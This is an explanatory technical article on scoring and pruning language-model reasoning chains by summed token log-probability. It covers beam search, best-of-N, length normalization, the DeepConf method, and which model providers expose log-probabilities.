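# Ranking and pruning chains of reasoning by summed token log-probability, and when the ranking misleads

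## How a language model assigns probability to its own reasoning

A large language model writes text one small piece, or token, at a time, and it computes a probability for each token before writing it. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities along a chain of reasoning gives the chain's summed log-probability. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes the probabilities in order to write. Engineers use the sum as a score to choose among finished chains, and to decide which unfinished chains to continue and which to drop. Beam search, for example, extends several chains at once and keeps the few with the best scores. The score measures how likely a text is under the model. It does not measure whether the reasoning is sound, and researchers are still working out when likely chains are also sound.

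### Tokens and the next-token distribution

A language model processes text as tokens. Most are whole words, and the rest are fragments of words, punctuation marks or single characters. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the model produces a real number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so that every probability is positive and they add up to one. These probabilities form the next-token distribution.

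*Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of four words. After the text "So long and thanks for", the logits 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The model picks one word, appends it to the text, and computes new probabilities for the next word. These depend on the question and on the model's own earlier words, so a mistake in the first line of a calculation affects every later probability.

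### From single tokens to a whole path

The chain rule of probability turns these token probabilities into the probability of a text. For a question $q$ and a text of $T$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$,

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T \mid q)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(w_t\mid q,w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

This is an exact identity, and the only practical way to write such probabilities down. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly $10^{470}$ possible texts of a hundred tokens (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*), but a hundred next-token distributions are enough to determine the probability of any one of them.

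Suppose a model is asked how many cars are in a car park after 2 cars join the 3 already there, and it answers "There are 5 cars". The calculation below uses invented probabilities.

| Token | Probability | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| There | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| are | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| 5 | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| cars | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| Whole text | 0.09 (product) | −2.41 (sum) |

Each entry in the last column is a token log-probability, and their sum is the logarithm of the product. If the model writes "6" instead of "5", with a probability of 0.05, and the other three values stay the same, the product falls to about 0.0056 and the sum to about −5.2. The score is therefore higher for the correct sentence, which is 16 times as probable. But the word that lowers the correct sentence's score most is its opening word, which has nothing to do with arithmetic. The model could have begun in several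 other ways, and that choice of wording lowers the score just as a doubtful number does.

Probabilities are at most one, so multiplying many of them can produce a number too small for the computer to represent, which is called underflow. To avoid this, language-model software stores and combines probabilities as logarithms throughout, as Jurafsky and Martin explain in *N-gram Language Models* (2026). For example, a path of 2,000 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each has a total probability of about $10^{-602}$, which standard 64-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Its summed log-probability is about −1,386, which the computer can easily represent. Using logarithms doesn't change the ranking, because a larger probability always has a larger logarithm.

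A text's total probability is useful mainly for ranking it against other texts. A text of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of about one in 38,000, even though every token was very likely. A very low score is therefore normal for any text of useful length.

Every added token lowers the sum or at best leaves it unchanged. To compare texts of different lengths, researchers therefore often use the mean log-probability, the sum divided by the number of tokens. Perplexity is the same quantity in another form:

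$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t\mid q,w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big).$$

The four-token answer above has a mean of −0.60 and a perplexity of 1.83. One can read perplexity as an effective number of options. In Jurafsky and Martin's toy language of three equally likely colour words, every text has a perplexity of 3. If "red" instead has a probability of 0.8 and the other two colours 0.1 each, the text "red red red red blue" has a perplexity of 1.89.

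### Written reasoning and the choice of tokens

A model can answer the car-park question with just "5", or it can first write that there are 3 cars already, that 2 more arrive, and that 3 + 2 = 5. The second way is chain-of-thought reasoning. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) uses this example and calls each chain of steps from question to answer a reasoning path. Barolo gives an architectural reason why writing out the steps helps. The model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so an immediate answer has to fit the whole computation into one or two tokens. The written steps are ordinary tokens, so the chain rule applies to them too, and the score of a reasoning path includes the explanation as well as the answer.

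A decoding method picks each token from the model's distribution. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so it gives the same output every time for a given prompt, but it can miss the most probable text. Suppose the best first token has a probability of 0.6 and its best successor 0.4, while another first token has a probability of 0.4 and a successor with 0.9. Greedy decoding produces the first pair, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and misses the second, which has 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

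Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "all" would follow "So long and thanks for" in 44% of draws. The temperature setting changes these probabilities by dividing every logit by a constant before the softmax. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, and a temperature of 10 brings all four words close to 0.25.

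Temperature makes the score ambiguous, because a token sampled at temperature 0.5 has one probability before the logits are divided by 0.5 and another after. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, define a path's probability by the model's unmodified distribution and treat a low temperature as a change in how tokens are drawn. Paths from different decoding methods can then be compared on a single scale.

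### Base models, post-trained models and reasoning models

The meaning of the probabilities depends on the model's training. The first stage, pretraining, adjusts the model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. This produces a base model, which continues text and may well follow a question with more questions. Further training on instructions with suitable responses, and then on human preferences between responses, produces a post-trained model, the kind familiar as an assistant.

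Post-training changes the probabilities themselves. In the standard formulation that Aboulalaâ sets out, training maximises a reward $r$ for each response while a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the model close to its earlier distribution. Taking logarithms of the ideal solution gives

$$\log P_{\text{new}}(y\mid q)=\log P_{\text{old}}(y\mid q)+\frac{r(q,y)}{\beta}-\log Z(q),$$

where $y$ is the response and the last term is the same for every response to one question. The new summed log-probability is thus the old one plus a bonus for reward. If the reward stands for human preference, a path can climb in the ranking because people like the way it reads.

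Reasoning models get further training in which the reward depends on a checkable result, such as the final answer to a mathematics problem. They write a long chain before they answer. The openly published family in *Olmo 3* (2025) includes a base model, an Instruct version for shorter, more direct responses, and a Think version that produces a reasoning trace first. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) allowed their reasoning models up to 60,000 tokens per attempt. They point out that a model may try and discard several candidate solutions within one attempt. Summing token log-probabilities over the whole trace then includes the discarded solutions.

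Most published experiments on summed log-probability use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because whoever runs such a model can read the probability of every token. The models tested rarely exceed about 32 billion parameters. It is uncertain how far the findings carry over to the strongest commercial systems.

### Selecting a path and judging the score

Suppose a model samples six paths for the car-park question, again with invented scores.

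| Path | Final answer | Summed log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | −6 |
| B | 5 | −8 |
| C | 5 | −9 |
| D | 5 | −11 |
| E | 1 | −12 |
| F | 6 | −14 |

Best-of-N samples N complete paths and returns the one with the highest score. Here N is six, and the method returns path A, whose answer is wrong. Majority voting, which Wang and colleagues introduced under the name self-consistency, ignores the scores and returns the most common final answer, which here is 5, with three of the six votes. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) notes that both methods take a lot of compute for models that reason at length, since each extra chain adds thousands of tokens. A third option uses a process reward model, a separate model trained to judge whether each step of a path is correct. If path A reached 6 by multiplying 3 by 2, a good process reward model would give that step a low score, even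 if its wording was highly probable.

Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct items above incorrect ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often a randomly drawn correct item has a higher score than a randomly drawn incorrect one. The table contains three correct and three incorrect paths, which make nine pairs. Each correct path scores higher than E and F but lower than A, so six of the nine pairs are ranked correctly and the AUROC is 0.67. That is better than the 0.5 expected from random ranking, but best-of-N still picks a wrong path because it selects only the top-scoring one, A. These nine pairs all come from one question. Del and colleagues, like many others, compute AUROC across all the questions in a test, which measures how well a score separates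 questions the model got right from questions it got wrong. That is a different task from choosing among several paths for the same question.

A predictor's scores are calibrated if their numerical values match how often its claims are true, so that about 80% of the claims given 80% are true. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a model that always reports a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones because every pair of answers ties. Its AUROC is exactly 0.5, since a tie earns half a point under the definition in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026). Conversely, a score can rank answers very well even if its values are meaningless as probabilities. The probability of a path does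 not measure how likely its answer is to be correct. The 0.09 for "There are 5 cars" is the chance of that exact wording, and it leaves out every other way of giving the same correct answer.

### Likely text and correct text

A language model's probabilities may help identify good reasoning because of how pretraining works. At each position, the training procedure penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If a context occurs a hundred times in the training text, and "5" follows in 95 cases and "6" in the other five, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives "5" a probability of 0.95 and "6" 0.05. People who write down sums and proofs mostly get them right, so a model trained on their writing should give correct continuations more probability than incorrect ones. If it does so at each step, the summed log-probability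 should be higher along a correct path.

Zenn and Geiping state this intuition and call it too simple, pointing to repeated findings that beam search, which looks for the most probable text, often makes the output worse. Aboulalaâ objects more generally that the training objective contains no term for truth, so a high probability marks a text as typical of what people write, and a false statement can be typical too. The 95-to-5 count also assumes a context that appears many times in the training text. A new problem can lead to contexts that don't appear there at all, and the model then has to generalise from similar ones.

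The intuition is therefore best treated as a hypothesis that, among the reasoning paths a model might write for a question, those with a higher summed log-probability are more often correct. The hypothesis would fail if faulty steps usually read as naturally as sound ones, or if differences in length and wording changed the sum more than errors do.

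## How beam search ranks and prunes partial reasoning

Best-of-N uses the summed log-probability once, to choose among finished paths. Beam search uses it repeatedly, while the model is still writing. The search holds a small number of prefixes at a time, the beam width, and works in a loop:

1. It extends every prefix in the beam in several different ways.
2. It adds the log-probability of the new text to each prefix's running total.
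3. It ranks all the extended prefixes together, whichever prefix they came from.
4. It keeps as many of the top-ranked ones as the beam width allows and deletes the others for good.

The loop ends when the paths are complete or reach a length limit, and the search returns the finished path with the highest total. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey of methods that spend extra computation on each question, treats the score $S$ as an interchangeable part of this loop. In standard beam search, $S$ is the summed log-probability, and some variants replace it with learned scores for prefixes or combine the two. Since the standard score is a sum, the search never has to score old text again. When it extends a prefix $z$ by new text $w$, it only adds the new term:

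$$S(z,w)=S(z)+\log P(w\mid q,z).$$

In the original algorithm, each extension $w$ is a single token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a beam width of 2, the model computes two next-token distributions, and the search ranks 100,000 candidates and keeps two. Both may come from the same prefix, in which case the search discards the other prefix. A beam width of 1 gives greedy decoding.

### A correct path that starts badly

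Suppose a model can begin a solution with step A, B or C, and that every path is three steps long. The table shows the most probable continuation of each. The remaining probability is spread across many other continuations, each too unlikely to matter.

| Path | Step probabilities | Total after step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.50 (−0.69) | 0.25 (−1.39) | 0.15 (−1.90) |
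| B | 0.3, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.30 (−1.20) | 0.18 (−1.71) | 0.11 (−2.23) |
| C | 0.2, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.20 (−1.61) | 0.19 (−1.66) | 0.18 (−1.71) |

The numbers in brackets are summed log-probabilities. With a beam width of 2, the search keeps A and B after the first step and deletes C. It then extends A and B to the end and returns A, with a probability of 0.15. C would have finished with 0.18. It ranks third after one step, second after two and first after three, so the first step is the only one at which a beam of two would drop it. A real path could follow this pattern if it opened with an unusual method, such as setting up an equation where most people would count, and each later line then followed almost automatically.

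Best-first search can avoid this loss by always extending the highest-scoring prefix it has found anywhere in the tree. Adding text never raises the sum, so an unfinished prefix can't finish with a higher score than it has now. In the example, the search completes A, then returns to C and completes it with a probability of 0.1805. B's prefix has a probability of 0.18 by then and can't overtake C, so C is certain to be the most probable path. In real text, this guarantee takes a lot of computation and memory. Short prefixes nearly always have higher sums than long ones, so the search keeps returning to them, and the number of prefixes it has to store grows very fast. Beam search limits the work to a fixed amount per step, but it doesn't guarantee finding the most probable path.

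### Search errors and scoring errors

The example did not specify which path is correct. The three possibilities lead to different diagnoses:

| Correct path | Beam search, width 2 | Complete search | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | returns A, wrong | returns C, right | search error |
| B | returns A, wrong | returns C, wrong | scoring error |
| A | returns A, right | returns C, wrong | scoring error, hidden by the pruning |

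In a search error, the correct path would have had the highest final score, but the search pruned it before it was finished. In a scoring error, a wrong path has a higher final score than the correct one, so even a complete search would return a wrong path.

The two errors need different remedies. Widening the beam from 2 to 3 keeps C, which fixes the result if C is correct. If B is correct, the wider beam replaces one wrong answer with another, and if A is correct, it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. A narrow beam can therefore help by missing the most probable path when that path is wrong. This is one possible explanation for the finding, which Zenn and Geiping cite, that searching harder for probable text often makes the output worse.

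Anyone with a correct solution and access to the model can tell a search error from a scoring error. They sum the log-probabilities the model assigns to the solution's tokens and compare the total with that of the path beam search returned. If the correct solution scores higher, the search failed to find it. Otherwise, the score is at fault. But most questions have many correct solutions in different wordings, so a low score for one of them doesn't rule out a search error.

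### Whole steps in place of tokens

Token-level search is poorly suited to reasoning because a single token is seldom right or wrong by itself. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Beam Search*, give the example of Randy, who buys lunch and then spends a quarter of his remaining money on a $5 ice cream. The step "Randy has 5\*4=20 dollars left after buying lunch" is correct, but it would be wrong with 10\*4=40. When the model writes "5" or "10", there is not yet a complete claim to check. The candidates in a token-level beam also tend to differ by only a word or two, so variants of one idea can fill the whole beam.

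Zhu and colleagues therefore make the reasoning step the unit of the search. For each of $m$ prefixes, the model samples $n$ possible next steps, and the search ranks the $m \times n$ results and keeps the best $m$. The running total is

$$\Psi(r_1,\dots,r_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log P(r_i\mid q,r_1,\dots,r_{i-1}),$$

where $r_i$ is a whole step and each term is itself a sum over the tokens of that step. By the chain rule, a finished path has the same total at both levels. Only the points at which the search compares prefixes have changed.

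Token-level beam search compares unfinished prefixes with the same number of tokens, but whole steps vary in length, so a prefix can rank low simply because its last step was long. There are also far too many possible steps to list, so the search ranks only those the model samples. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a case in which the correct first step has a probability of at most one in 50, so 34 samples miss it at least half the time. Because sampling already favours probable steps, the model's probabilities influence both which steps are considered and how they rank.

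In *From Correctness to Utility* (2026), for example, a model with 3 or 8 billion parameters writes N candidate continuations per stage for each mathematics problem, with N between 4 and 100. The search keeps $b$ prefixes and extends each N/b times. Each stage adds at most 256 tokens to a path, and the search runs for at most 24 stages. A single path can therefore reach 6,144 tokens, about a tenth of what Del and colleagues allowed their reasoning models. With N = 8, one question can take up to 49,152 tokens.

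If $b$ equals N, each prefix gets one continuation and the search prunes nothing until the end, which is the same as best-of-N. If $b$ is 1, all the candidates at each stage continue a single prefix. *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards* (2025) describes a search with $b = 1$ and reports that it takes exactly as much computation as best-of-N, since both methods generate N versions of every step. A smaller $b$ makes the search rely more on scores for unfinished reasoning.

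These two studies rank prefixes with separately trained evaluators. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) does the same, with a version of beam search that accumulates scores from an external verifier. Zhu and colleagues also replace the log-probability, arguing that a model's confidence cannot be used to verify whether a step follows from its premises. They give this as a reason for their design but do not test it separately.

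### A test on questions about images

In *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning*, Ahmadpour, Meighani and colleagues (2025) ran step-level beam search on models that answer questions about images, using the model's own confidence as the score. They kept two prefixes and prompted the model through five steps: describe the image, understand the question, reason, evaluate the choices and answer. They call the method efficient and simple, but warn that it may miss errors of logic and coherence, particularly in complex tasks.

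The tests used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on two benchmarks: MathVista, which covers mathematical reasoning about images, and MMMU, which has college-level questions from many subjects. Best-of-N and majority voting each used five complete chains. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark and model | One chain of thought | Beam search | Best-of-N by confidence | Majority voting |
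|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista, Qwen2.5-VL | 69.7 | 68.7 | 75.4 | 79.6 |
| MathVista, Mulberry | 62.1 | 59.7 | 64.5 | 70.6 |
| MathVista, InternVL2.5 | 63.0 | 62.1 | 66.4 | 73.5 |
| MMMU, Qwen2.5-VL | 38.1 | 39.1 | 42.4 | 45.2 |
| MMMU, Mulberry | 39.0 | 34.0 | 35.7 | 40.5 |
| MMMU, InternVL2.5 | 45.2 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 42.9 |

Ahmadpour and colleagues also built a version of beam search that takes its scores from a separate verifier. They state that the open models' MMMU results used the confidence score instead. For MathVista, they state only that the open models used no closed-source verifier. Their external verifier, Gemini 2 Flash, is closed-source, so the MathVista results almost certainly come from the confidence score too.

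Beam search did worse than a single chain of thought in five of the six comparisons, but some of the gaps are tiny. The MathVista percentages all fit a sample of 211 questions. If that was the sample size, Qwen2.5-VL answered 145 questions correctly with beam search and 147 with a single chain, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Majority voting got 168 correct, a gap that is much harder to attribute to chance.

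Best-of-N prunes nothing, so when it returns a wrong chain even though one of the five is correct, the error comes from the score. It did worse than majority voting in all six comparisons, which suggests scoring errors. On MMMU, choosing the most confident of five chains even gave Mulberry and InternVL2.5 fewer correct answers than writing a single chain. Beam search used the same kind of score and did worse than best-of-N in every row of the table. This would be expected if confidence is a weaker guide to correctness for partial chains than for finished ones, but the experiment can't establish that, because a beam of two also explores less than five full chains do.

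It is also unclear which score the search uses. Ahmadpour and colleagues describe summing the log-probabilities, but their appendix defines confidence as the mean log-probability. The two can rank the same prefixes differently when steps vary in length.

On MMMU, ranking by the verifier gave higher accuracy than ranking by confidence for all three models, with 47.1% against 42.4% for Qwen2.5-VL and gains of 1.4 points for each of the other two. But the verifier, Gemini 2 Flash, is a much stronger model. It answered 61.0% of the MMMU questions correctly without any special method, while the open models scored between 28.6% and 39.5%, so part of its advantage in ranking may come from its ability to solve the questions itself. The "beam search" results for closed models on MMMU don't bear on pruning, because the verifier ranked complete solutions that the model had generated independently. The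 third benchmark, MMBench, has no beam-search results. It mostly tests recognition of things in images, and writing out the reasoning did little for accuracy.

### What the score costs and who can compute it

Getting the log-probabilities takes almost no extra computation, whereas a verifier has to process every candidate step separately. Most of the computation in beam search goes into generating candidates that the search then deletes. In *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning*, Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023) combined the model's probabilities with its own judgement of each step and sampled 16 continuations per prefix. On a set of school-level word problems, their search used about 27,700 tokens per question, compared with 300 for one chain and 7,400 for majority voting. Their count includes the text that the model read to judge its steps, which a search based on log-probability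 alone would not need.

With an open-weight model, researchers can compute log-probabilities even for the tokens of a long reasoning trace, and can restart the model from any prefix. Some companies that host models also provide log-probabilities. DeepInfra, for example, returns the natural logarithm of each generated token's probability and up to 20 alternative tokens at each position.

The large commercial providers offer much less. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request log-probabilities only if they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so those two provide no log-probabilities. Even when log-probabilities are available, they cover only the tokens in the visible message, according to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*. A developer can ask such a model to write its steps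 into the answer and score those, but can't score a reasoning model's hidden reasoning. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers found that the earlier GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 returned log-probabilities with reasoning switched off, while other models in the GPT-5 series rejected the request.

Developers who call Anthropic's Claude models through the OpenAI SDK get no log-probabilities. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the log-probability settings are ignored and the matching response field is always empty. The response also omits Claude's reasoning. Anthropic's own interface can return a summary of that reasoning, but the summary is not a substitute here because its wording differs from the text the model reasoned with.

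In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini models on Google's cloud platform and recommended them for building more reliable applications. Developers later complained in the thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests which used to work had begun to fail. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug, and the reply on Google's forum was that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return log-probabilities.

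DeepSeek shows more of the reasoning itself. In the mode described in its *Thinking Mode* documentation, the response contains the chain of thought as text, separate from the answer. Four sampling settings have no effect in this mode, and log-probabilities are not among them.

For the strongest closed models, then, only the companies that run them can rank reasoning by summed log-probability.

### The argument for pruning

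The case for pruning by summed log-probability rests on four premises.

1. Scores of different paths are comparable. If one prefix has a higher total than another, the gap should reflect the quality of the reasoning rather than the length or wording of the steps.

2. Among paths for the same question, more probable ones are more often correct. This is the hypothesis about likely text and correct text, applied to the choice that the search actually faces. Where this premise fails, the result is scoring errors, and a wider beam does not help.

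3. The correct path ranks high enough at every intermediate step. It need not come first, but it has to stay within the beam width each time the search prunes. In the worked example, C fails this test once and is lost, although it has the best final score. Best-of-N does not need this premise, because it ranks only finished paths.

4. Taking the top scores does not mainly select noise. Suppose that being correct raises a path's score by 1 on average, while accidents of wording move scores up and down with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 2. A correct path then outscores a wrong one 64% of the time. But if one correct path competes with 99 wrong ones, it comes first only about 3% of the time, because the luckiest of the 99 typically gains about 5 points from wording alone.

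## Why path length distorts the score

The first premise of the argument for pruning is that the scores of different paths are comparable. Differences in length undermine this premise most directly. The sum can only fall as a path grows, so a path that spells out its reasoning is at a disadvantage against one that skips steps. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this disadvantage but introduces new ones.

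### The sum and the mean can choose different paths

Suppose a short path has 40 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, and a long path has 120 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95. The third row of the table is the short path with 80 very predictable filler tokens added.

| Path | Tokens | Summed log-probability | Mean log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 40 at 0.9 | −4.2 | −0.105 |
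| Long | 120 at 0.95 | −6.2 | −0.051 |
| Short, padded | 40 at 0.9, 80 at 0.99 | −5.0 | −0.042 |

The sum ranks the short path first because its whole text is about seven times as probable as the long path's, but the mean ranks the long path first because its tokens are more probable on average. If the long path had 82 tokens or fewer, it would rank first on both scores. Neither score shows which path is correct, so the choice between sum and mean decides the ranking regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

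Averaging compares two paths fairly when they make the same argument at different lengths and their tokens are equally predictable, because their means are equal even though their sums differ. But the mean also rises when a path contains a lot of easily predicted text. The filler in the third row, which could be a restatement of the question, lowers the sum by 0.8 but lifts the mean above that of the long path, although the reasoning hasn't changed. Repetition can also raise the mean. After a model has written a sentence several times, it usually gives the next copy a probability close to one, so a path stuck in a loop can finish with a very high mean.

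Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, measured the effect of padding. They gave Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, 24 short factual questions, such as the colour of snow, and recorded its answers. Then they filled the reasoning space with the numbers from 1 up to 20,000 and scored the whole text again with the same answer at the end. At every length, they checked that the model would still have given that answer. The summed score got steadily worse as the count grew, because every number added another negative term. The mean per token moved towards the value typical of counting, which is highly predictable. Both scores changed a great deal even though the answer stayed the same.

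The mean also depends on how a path divides its text into steps. In *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected 20 solutions to each of 800 mathematics problems from four reasoning models. They scored the solutions with a smaller model and kept the five with the highest mean for each problem. These solutions had consistently longer steps. The first token of a step has a low probability because the reasoning could go in several directions there, and when steps are longer, first tokens make up a smaller share of the solution. In one example from the paper, the eight-token step "But again, only some cases are covered" has a mean of −2.15, and its first token has a log-probability of −6.69. A 67-token step that also opens with "But again" has a mean of −0.41, even though its first token has a log-probability of −5.48.

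Wang, Miao and colleagues selected better training solutions when they left the first token of every step out of the average. A 4-billion-parameter base model trained on these solutions averaged 44.6% over six measures of mathematical accuracy, compared with 31.4% when trained on solutions selected by the plain mean. The experiment tests solutions as training data and scores text that other models wrote, so the effect may be smaller when a model ranks its own paths. The sum does not dilute a first token's low score over a longer step, as the mean does, but in the published examples the first token of each new step still lowers the sum by five to seven points, so a path broken into many short steps does badly on both scores.

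### Length normalization in machine translation

Machine translation researchers ran into the same problem in the 2010s, when neural systems began generating translations token by token with beam search. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) varied the beam width for eight language pairs. In almost every case, translations got worse once the beam exceeded an optimal width, mainly because wider beams produced shorter translations. The optimal width ranged from 4 (Czech to English) to about 30 (English to Romanian).

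Yang, Huang and Ma explained this in *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018). A translation is finished when the system writes an end marker. A wider beam holds more candidates, so the search finds an end marker earlier, and the resulting short translations have higher sums than longer ones. In an example from the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), the English original mentions the Tory party, but the German for "Her husband is a former councillor" scores higher than a translation that includes the party. Greedy decoding included the party, while a wide beam found the shorter, incomplete sentence. A narrow beam hides this scoring error, and the survey likens relying on narrow beams to "fighting fire with fire".

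The usual remedy was length normalization, that is, ranking by the mean instead of the sum. It helped only in part. Koehn and Knowles found that it raised the best achievable quality for five of the eight language pairs, but quality still dropped when the beam became wide enough. An alternative adds a fixed reward $r$ for every word:

$$S_{\text{reward}}(y)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})+r\,T,$$

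where $x$ is the source sentence and $y$ the translation. In the worked example, any reward above 0.024 per token moves the 120-token path ahead of the 40-token path, so someone has to tune $r$ on examples with known answers. Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, compared the two corrections and found the word reward slightly better. By their account, correcting for length almost eliminated the harm from wide beams.

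Yang and colleagues improved on length normalization by training a small network to predict the proper length from the source sentence. In their tests on Chinese to English, the uncorrected translations were 87% as long as the human ones. Length normalization with a wide beam raised this only to 88%, while predicted lengths raised it to 98% or 99%. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 32.9 to 34.3 with normalization and to about 36.2 with predicted lengths. A source sentence largely determines how long its translation should be, but a reasoning problem, such as a mathematics question, gives little indication of how many tokens a sound solution needs.

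Normalization also affects when a search can stop. A search that ranks by the sum can stop as soon as a finished path has the highest score, but one that ranks by the mean may have to continue, because the mean of an unfinished path can still rise. Yang and colleagues gained about 0.9 BLEU points just by letting the normalized search run until no unfinished path could outscore the best finished one.

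### Short reasoning is more often correct

Longer solutions from reasoning models are often worse, whereas a translation that is too short has left something out. *ShorterBetter* (2025) tested two small reasoning models on 150 mathematics problems, sampling ten solutions to each problem and keeping the problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. For the same problem, incorrect solutions were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,910 tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model. A score that simply falls with length would rank these solutions better than chance.

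The link is strong enough to compete with elaborate confidence measures, but it is not stable across benchmarks. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.93 for output length alone across eight models on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Length worked equally well on average for models with and without reasoning training. Of the signals in that study, length transferred worst to other benchmarks, where its AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.22.

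This makes it hard to tell whether a good AUROC for summed log-probability reflects anything besides length. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) describes a related problem. If the score and the test of correctness both depend on length, the AUROC can be too high or too low. A token limit can cause this in reasoning experiments. Chains that reach the limit without an answer count as wrong, and because they are also the longest, the sum ranks them low regardless of the quality of their steps.

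Braun and colleagues controlled for length by sorting the answers to each benchmark into ten groups of similar length and computing the AUROC within each group. They tested three open reasoning models with roughly 24 to 31 billion parameters on four benchmarks. The AUROC of length alone fell from 0.686 to 0.524, as expected, while that of the mean log-probability fell by only 0.016 from 0.669. On these models, the mean therefore contains information that length does not. But the comparison is across different questions, where difficulty can lower both confidence and accuracy, so it is weak evidence about choosing among paths for one question.

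Where length predicts quality, removing all of its influence on the score would be a mistake. In such cases, *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) uses labelled examples to estimate how quality changes with length, then removes only the part of the score's length trend that quality doesn't explain.

### DeepConf and the least confident window

A mean over a whole path has another weakness. A chain of 20,000 tokens can go wrong within a few hundred, and the average will hardly move. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, proposed a method called DeepConf that looks for the weakest stretch instead. It starts from a token confidence,

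$$C_t=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_t^{(j)},$$

where $P_t^{(j)}$ is the probability of the $j$-th most probable token at position $t$. Despite the minus sign, a high value means high confidence. If one token takes nearly all the probability, the others have tiny probabilities with large negative logarithms. With $k=3$, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give a confidence of 3.1, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.1.

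DeepConf's confidence measures how concentrated the distribution was at each position, not the log-probability of the token the model wrote. If sampling selects one of the tokens with a probability of 0.01, the token log-probability is −4.6, but the confidence is still 3.1. An unlikely choice affects the score only through the distributions that follow it.

The method averages token confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and scores each chain by its lowest window average. Offline, Fu and colleagues sample 512 complete chains per question, keep the top-scoring 10% or 90%, and take a majority vote weighted by each chain's confidence. Online, they first complete 16 chains and use their scores to set a threshold, then stop any later chain as soon as its current window's average falls below it. They stop sampling once one answer holds 95% of the vote weight.

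The table gives some of their offline results, as percentages of correct answers. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions. Each filter keeps the top 10% of chains. The results in the last column are based on only the final 2,048 tokens of each chain.

| Model and benchmark | Majority vote | Mean confidence | Lowest window | Final tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 86.7 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
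| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6 | 84.3 | 79.0 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6 | 74.0 | 77.9 | 75.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9 | 80.3 | 92.0 | 88.9 |
| Average of 23 combinations | 83.0 | 83.9 | 84.4 | 84.5 |

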